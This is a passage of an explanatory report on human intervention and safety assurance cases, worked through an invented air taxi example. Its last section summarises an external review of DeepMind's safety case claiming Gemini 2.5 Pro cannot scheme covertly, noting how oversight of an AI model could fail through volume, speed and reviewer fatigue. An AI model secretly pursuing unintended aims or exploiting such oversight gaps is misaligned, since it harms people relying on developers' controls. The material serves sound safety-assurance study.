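The other set contained 26 accidents. Investigators named a malfunction as a factor in 15% of them, or about four. The two sets can't be combined to show that pilots rescue 11 aircraft out of 15, because they were selected by different rules and neither covers every serious malfunction. Over 60% of the accidents also involved errors in manual flying, and in more than half the pilots were out of the loop.

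The group's data on normal flights avoid this selection. Trained observers watched 9,155 flights and recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on about 20% of them. Most of the malfunctions were presumably minor, and many would have done no harm even if the crew had ignored them, so these data can't be used to calculate a rescue rate either. But they do show that pilots routinely deal with faulty equipment.

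Individual cases are better evidence that people can handle what designers missed. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power low on the approach to Heathrow, which had never happened before. The crew kept control, and the aircraft hit the ground with its wings level. In 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 burst and damaged many systems at once. The crew worked through a large number of messages and landed safely.

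Procedures also have gaps in less dramatic situations, and crews who improvise do not always succeed. *A Review of ASRS Reports*, which draws on reports that pilots submit to a US safety database, quotes a pilot who could find no checklist for landing gear that would not retract. Another crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and tried a checklist meant for use in flight, and their aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway.

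The working group heard concerns that failures not covered by any procedure may become more common, because highly integrated electronics can fail in more combinations than a manufacturer can test. If so, pilots' ability to improvise will matter more as aircraft become more automated, while they get fewer chances to practise it.

### Removing the need for a person, or preserving what people can do

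One response is to design the aircraft so that safety never depends on timely human action. Rushby wants automation that "never gives up". It should hand over in an orderly way, as human pilots do, and keep flying the aircraft if it can't. He points to the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Pilots have a simple rule for that situation, which is to hold pitch and thrust steady, and a machine could have followed it.

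The arithmetic supports this position when a failure is foreseeable and leaves only seconds to respond. People and machines are likely to have trouble with the same cases, and no practical trial can show that pilots succeed 9,999 times in 10,000. The redesigned MCAS is a good example, because comparing two sensors is a better safeguard than adding instructions to the manual. But the automation can only keep coping with situations its design covers in some way. Rushby also warns that such a function could become an excuse for weak design, or a trap if it activates by mistake.

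Neogi and colleagues start from the premise that every design process misses some hazards. They think people are currently the main source of recovery from these hazards, and want designers to divide the work so that people can still intervene. Nobody knows how much safety human intervention provides. Investigators study accidents closely, but there is hardly any record when a pilot prevents one. Neogi and colleagues say that data on how people succeed are limited. Keeping people able to intervene also means that some of their interventions may cause harm.

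The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about what a safety analysis may claim and the second is about what a cockpit should contain. A designer who claims no credit for the pilot in a foreseen emergency can still give the pilot a clear display, a working control and regular practice. Rushby wants the machine to take advice, and cites the Qantas crew as a case where the people were right. The positions conflict mainly when money or weight is short, because a manual control that gets no credit is easy to delete from a design, and so is the training to use it.

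For the air taxi, an automatic climb that uses an independent position source could handle the foreseen sensor errors, with no credit for the pilot. But the pilot is the only protection against a blocked landing pad, because the copilot cannot see a vehicle on it. Suppose a vehicle blocks the pad on 1 landing in 100,000, and 300 unsuspecting pilots in a row notice it in a simulator and climb away in time. The designers could then claim, with 95% confidence, that pilots would miss fewer than 1 in 100 blocked pads, or fewer than 1 in 10 million landings overall. This claim is valid only if the simulated landings include dark vehicles, rain and dusk as often as real landings on blocked pads do.

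## The assurance argument, premise by premise

The claim that pilots would miss a blocked landing pad on fewer than 1 landing in 10 million holds only if the simulated pads resemble real ones, the pilots did not expect a vehicle, and they still had room to climb away. An assurance case sets out such conditions so that other people can check them. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, defines it in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* as a claim about a property of a system, such as that it is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting, with arguments and evidence to support the claim.

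Many regulators require such a case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that international rules make a safety argument a condition of approval for automated road vehicles. Lawyers may also look for flaws in the same argument after a crash.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram contains the strategy for breaking that goal into smaller ones, and a circle contains a "solution", meaning a piece of evidence. Other shapes at the side give the context in which a goal applies and the assumptions behind it. In words, one branch of the air taxi's diagram might be:

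- Goal: pilots notice a position warning in time.
- Context: daylight landings, qualified pilots and version 4 of the copilot's software.
- Strategy: argue from how pilots respond when they don't expect a fault.
- Solution: the report of a simulator trial with 300 pilots.
- Assumption: a fault in the simulator surprises pilots as much as one in flight.

Another notation, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, gives more prominence to the reasoning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. This rule is easy to leave out, because a diagram can show a trial report under a goal without showing why the trial proves the goal.

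A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It may contradict the claim (a pilot missed a warning last week), weaken the evidence (pilots in the trial had heard about it from colleagues) or cast doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim (the trial was sound, but it simulated daylight and the taxis also fly at dusk). Repeating the daylight trial with twice as many pilots would not resolve the doubt about dusk.

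### The air taxi's seven premises

Suppose the air taxi has one pilot, a copilot that compares position sources, and no automatic climb. The copilot follows a dangerously wrong position on 1 landing in 100,000, and the designers want no more than 1 uncorrected failure in 10 million landings, so they must claim that pilots correct at least 99% of these failures. All the figures are invented. The claim needs seven premises, and if any one is false, good evidence for the others cannot make up for it.

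| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The designers know which failures need the pilot | Hazard analyses and incident records |
| 2. Each failure becomes visible in time | Tests that start each fault and time the warning |
| 3. The pilot notices it | Trials with pilots who don't expect a fault |
| 4. The pilot understands enough to choose well | Trials in which the copilot sometimes recommends the wrong sensor |
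| 5. The pilot has the authority, means and time to act | Proofs that the software carries out the pilot's decision, tests of the controls, and measured response times |
| 6. The correction leads to a safe state | Flight tests of the climb, and records of battery reserves and free landing pads |
| 7. All this holds in the same event, at the required rate, and still holds after updates and loss of practice | Trials of whole events, repeated during service |

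*The failures are known.* Nobody can prove that a list of failures is complete. The 2021 copilot's rule for judging sensors, for example, did not allow for a lidar error that spreads to the inertial unit. Flight experience reveals such gaps slowly. After 50,000 landings without a new kind of failure, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that new kinds occur on fewer than about 1 landing in 17,000. The designers' best reply is to limit the 99% claim to the failures on their list. They can also teach pilots a response that works for many causes, such as climbing away when the ground doesn't match the map. That may save an aircraft from an unlisted failure, but the designers can't quantify that benefit.

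*Each failure becomes visible in time.* Engineers can start every listed fault in a simulator and time the warning. But two sources may give the same wrong position, and then there is no warning. A radio beacon on the landing pad would reveal the error if it shares nothing with the copilot. The claim then covers only pads with a working beacon, so somebody has to check the beacon before each flight.

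*The pilot notices.* A trial measures how watchful pilots are at the time of the trial. A pilot who has since made 2,000 uneventful landings may be much less watchful, and the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it had reached that state after only half an hour. The company can respond by continuing to test pilots, for example by simulating sensor disagreements during cruise. This only partly answers the objection, because a pilot in cruise has more time and less to do than one on final approach.

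*The pilot understands enough to choose well.* The main worry is a wrong recommendation that sounds right, like the predictions that misled hospital clinicians even when they had as much time as they wanted. Designers can address this better by giving the pilot a simple rule than by collecting more evidence. If the rule is to climb whenever the aircraft is below a set height and its position sources disagree, the pilot no longer has to work out which sensor is wrong. The premise then requires only that the pilot recognise a disagreement and follow the rule. The rule will cause some needless climbs, and it doesn't help when all the sources agree on a wrong position.

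*The pilot has the authority, means and time.* Engineers can prove or measure much of this premise. It is harder to rule out that a pilot has the authority on paper but hesitates to use it, because each abandoned landing costs the company money and may lead to an awkward talk with a manager. The evidence is in personnel files more than in engineering data, and includes how often managers questioned a climb and whether pilots who climbed more often than others lost work.

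*The correction leads to a safe state.* Flight tests can show that a fully loaded aircraft clears the roofs on a hot day, but it also needs somewhere to land. If GPS interference makes 12 air taxis climb away within a minute and only 4 free pads are in reach, 8 aircraft have nowhere to land, even though every pilot acted correctly. The operator can address this with a larger battery reserve, more pads, and a limit on how many taxis fly at once. Each measure costs money every day, so the case also needs evidence that the operator keeps to them.

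*All this holds together and continues to hold.* If the designers divide the permitted 1% of uncorrected failures equally among premises 2 to 6, each premise may fail in only 0.2% of cases. Showing this for one premise takes about 1,500 trials without a failure, and five such results at 95% confidence each guarantee only 75% confidence that all five are true. Testing the whole event, from the first fault to a safe landing, can show the 1% limit directly with about 300 pilots and no failures. It also tests how one step affects the next, such as when a pilot notices late and then rushes the choice.

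Software updates are the most awkward defeater for this last premise. If the company changes the copilot every month and repeats the trial each time, it needs 3,600 unsuspecting pilots a year. It could instead stop the copilot from learning between releases and decide beforehand which changes would invalidate which evidence. A new rule for comparing sensors would invalidate the whole trial, but a new map colour might have no effect on the evidence. Lee and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an application depends on an AI model that another company updates without notice. An air taxi operator in that position could not tell whether the copilot now flying was the one it had tested.

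### What published guidance asks about people

The closest published relative of this argument concerns test drivers. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose three premises for a credible case. The driver must be alert and able to respond in time, must handle the car's failures adequately, and must face a pattern of failures that a person can supervise effectively. The last of these is easily overlooked. The rate of uncorrected failures is the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that the driver doesn't correct, and that share tends to grow as the car improves. In an invented example:

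| Stage of development | Dangerous failures in 10,000 hours | Share the driver misses | Uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Middle | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Late | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |

The middle stage is the most dangerous, even though the car fails only a tenth as often as it did at first. A developer who relaxes supervision as the car improves would do so when the danger is greatest. Attention will fall at different rates in different test programmes, so each developer has to measure the rate.

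A company can't replace this argument by citing UL 4600, a widely known standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) states that the standard's third edition assumes the vehicle operates without human supervision. Drivers' responsibilities, vigilance and ability to accept control are all out of scope. The standard does cover people who maintain the vehicle or walk in front of it, and it generally covers whether the vehicle performs its own part of a handover properly. An air taxi could therefore conform to the standard with a strong case that its copilot does its part in a takeover, but no case that the pilot does. UL adds that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and does not benchmark the road testing of prototypes.

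The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, known as SACE, also concentrates on the machine. McDermid and colleagues describe eight phases, from defining the operating context to verification. At the end of each phase, designers fill in a ready-made argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation. One phase covers a system that leaves its intended conditions when handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. Designers then have to show how the system stays safe by itself, a useful requirement for anyone who might otherwise just write that the operator takes over.

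York also publishes shorter entries on particular assurance problems. One of them, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Human/machine interactions*, asks engineers to identify how interactions between people and the system could lead to departures from required behaviour, and how these would affect the safety requirements. The entry's practical guidance reads only "To be determined". Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) have continued to develop the general framework, issuing version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* in July 2026.

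The Safety Critical Systems Club has more to offer on people. Its 2022 guidance contains four objectives:

- Any safety-related demands on people are reasonable.
- People have suitable interfaces to the system.
- Users and maintainers receive appropriate training.
- The system has appropriate protection against people who want to cause harm.

The club says that asking people to do unreasonable things cannot make a system safe. A task for any member of the public should be less demanding than one for selected and certified staff. For system updates, it suggests retraining people either at set intervals, with a limit on how much the system may change in between, or whenever a measure of accumulated change passes a threshold. It also warns that companies may cut retraining to save money.

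McDermid and colleagues object that general frameworks of this kind, including the Safety Critical Systems Club's, mostly lack objective criteria for compliance. The objection is fair, since "reasonable" is not quantified, though York's own entry on people is no more exact. The club conceded in 2022 that its objectives had a stronger basis in theory than in practice. It published a newer version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in February 2024.

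Alves and colleagues at Honeywell, writing with Rushby, come closest to the air taxi case because they consider airliners in which a machine takes over some or all of one pilot's role. They start from what two human pilots do for each other and turn it into requirements for the machine. They worry especially that the pilot's picture of the aircraft's state may come to differ from the machine's, which would undermine the premises about noticing and understanding. They also want automation to resolve more safety concerns itself, so that the argument depends less on the person. They propose combining simulation with formal checking inside an assurance case.

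None of this guidance gives designers a ready way to turn "the team is safe" into a testable requirement for the pilot. *Beyond Human Error*, a CRUSER project page from the US Naval Postgraduate School, says more broadly that no current method links the properties people want from a whole system to requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams.

### Keeping the claim true in service

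An air taxi company with 100,000 landings a year would have about one dangerous position error a year. At that rate, it could take centuries to find out whether its pilots correct 99% of these errors. The company therefore needs measurements that reveal problems before an accident happens.

UL 4600 calls safety-related measurements of this kind safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as how often one sensor channel fails to detect a pedestrian, from lagging ones, such as collisions. It also warns against applying the label to measures that have nothing to do with safety, such as a smooth ride. An air taxi company can avoid this by tying each indicator to a premise and deciding beforehand what reading would cast doubt on it:

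| Indicator | Premise it tests | Investigate | Suspend the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated alerts that pilots miss or answer too late | The pilot notices | More than 4 in 400 | 9 or more in 400 |
| Response times | The pilot has time | The slowest 5% take over 5 seconds, with a limit of 7 | Not on this reading alone |
| Needless takeovers | The pilot understands enough to choose well | The rate doubles or halves | A takeover puts an aircraft in danger |
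| Failures of a kind not on the list | The failures are known | Every one | One that could have killed someone |
| Real failures that nobody corrected | The whole claim | – | One, even if the aircraft landed safely |

The rate of needless takeovers needs both an upper and a lower limit. A sharp rise may mean that pilots have lost confidence in the copilot or that it gives too many false alerts. A sharp fall may mean that pilots have stopped checking the copilot, even though it looks like an improvement.

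For response times, the table uses the slowest 5% because an average would hide the few pilots who run out of time.

The limit of 9 missed alerts is based on 100 pilots each seeing about four simulated alerts a quarter, or about 400 in all. If the true miss rate is exactly 1%, 9 or more misses will occur in about 2% of quarters, so the company will rarely suspend the claim unnecessarily. If the rate has risen to 3%, the rule will detect this within one quarter about 85% of the time.

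That rule applies only once the claim is probably false. A regulator could reasonably be stricter and suspend the claim as soon as the evidence stops supporting it. However, one quarter's 400 alerts support a miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, only if pilots miss none of them. Even pilots who miss just 0.5% of alerts would fail that test in six quarters out of seven. Pooling a year's results helps, because 1,600 alerts support the claim with up to nine misses. Nine misses are therefore acceptable when spread over a year, but are a reason to stop if they all fall in one quarter. The yearly figure can hide a recent decline in pilots' performance, so the company should watch the quarterly figure too.

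The calculation relies on pilots responding to simulated alerts as they would to real ones. Pilots who see four simulated alerts a quarter may learn to expect them and respond better to them than to a real disagreement near the ground. Because this would make the scores too high, the company should be cautious about relying on a good score but still take a bad one seriously.

Once the claim is suspended, the company can no longer count on the pilot to correct these failures. It can keep flying only if it makes up the difference another way, perhaps by adding a second pilot or limiting flights to places where an independent monitor can trigger a climb. The company should choose the alternative, and decide who has the power to order it, before the first passenger flight. Otherwise a bad reading may go unused, as Uber's camera recordings of its test operators did.

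The Safety Critical Systems Club makes a similar distinction for flights outside the intended conditions. A single excursion requires immediate action to keep the aircraft safe. If excursions become routine, the requirements, the assumptions behind the testing or the operators' training must change. An air taxi whose case covers only daylight needs a new one if it often lands at dusk, even if every dusk landing has gone well.

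Lee and colleagues want the case to change along with the system. They argue that engineers of traditional systems could specify behaviour in advance, whereas developers of modern AI often discover what a model can do only after training it. They offer templates for common arguments, including one for updates and one for showing that a new system is no worse than an existing one. They also propose software that links claims to current measurements and keeps every approved version for later audit. Their worked example is a government tool for evaluating tenders, so the approach is still unproven in settings where people have only seconds to act.

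An air taxi maker could claim that its pilot and copilot are "no worse than the existing system" of two human pilots, but it would need data on the dangerous failures of both kinds of crew to support that claim. Airlines know much more about the accidents of human crews than about the errors that one pilot quietly corrects for the other.

### Whether an assurance case misleads its own authors

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to go into service, and their job is to find reasons why it is safe. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. If the case is long and full of diagrams, they and the managers who sign it may assume that somebody must have checked everything.

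In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. A safety case for the air taxi could go wrong in the same way if the people writing it began with a few thousand safe landings and looked for reasons to explain them.

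Writing down defeaters is one remedy, because it makes the team look for reasons it might be wrong. Teams often record these doubts carelessly or not at all. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers, sets out 16 criteria for a good record and proposes a one-page form built around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. On the form, the team records who raised the doubt and with what expertise, what would make the team reconsider it, and what risk remains after the doubt is addressed. The form also has space for the team's reasons for dismissing a doubt, so that a later reviewer can disagree with them.

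Their example resembles the air taxi's problem. A drone detects other aircraft by combining radio signals, radar and cameras. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. But in glare or broken cloud the sensors can disagree, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, this delayed the evasive manoeuvre by more than 1.5 seconds in two of eight test flights, and combining badly calibrated sensors can also amplify an error they share.

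The recorded remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This removes one cause of disagreement but does not fix bad calibration, which the card lists as the deeper reason for doubt. A reader can spot the mismatch because the reason and the remedy are on the same page. The card leaves the defeater open and lists the failure of several sensors at once as a remaining risk.

Gohar and colleagues tried the form on two systems themselves and left studies with other users to future work. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills the record with minor doubts it can easily answer and leaves out the serious ones. The number of closed defeaters is therefore a bad measure of safety. An air taxi team could close 50 doubts about the colours on the display and never ask whether two sensors share an error.

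Independent reviewers have less reason to avoid the serious doubts. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested this on Google DeepMind's published safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Part of its argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm.

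Barrett and colleagues objected that the case never adequately specified how oversight would work in practice. It left out which teams would use the model, for what purposes, and what checks would apply to each use. They also doubted the comparison with employees. AI systems can work faster and on a larger scale, many copies can make the same mistake, and they may produce more than people can realistically review. Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, time pressure and fatigue from too many alerts.

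They also found severe harm that had required no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. (These were accidents, so they show how weak such controls can be more than they show what a scheming model would need.)

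An air taxi case would have the same gap if it stated only that "the pilot monitors the copilot." It would need the premises about noticing, understanding and acting in time to fill that gap. For an AI model inside a company, somebody would have to name the reviewers, count how much output each one checks, and measure how many planted errors they catch.

Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, a demanding one that the case may not have been meant to meet. DeepMind had already identified some of the related weaknesses, and the reviewers praised it for publishing the case. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the review method, so the method's success here is not independent evidence that it works.

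Even so, six people working about one day a week for three months, with little help from the developer, found problems that affect what the case can justify. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. They also advise reviewers to work out how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's account, because reviewers who read it first tend to look where the developer looked.

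Comparing two separate reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many defeaters both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 serious defeaters in the air taxi's case and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters. If it also found about half of all serious defeaters, the total is about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain unnoticed. This estimate is probably too low, since a defeater that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other.
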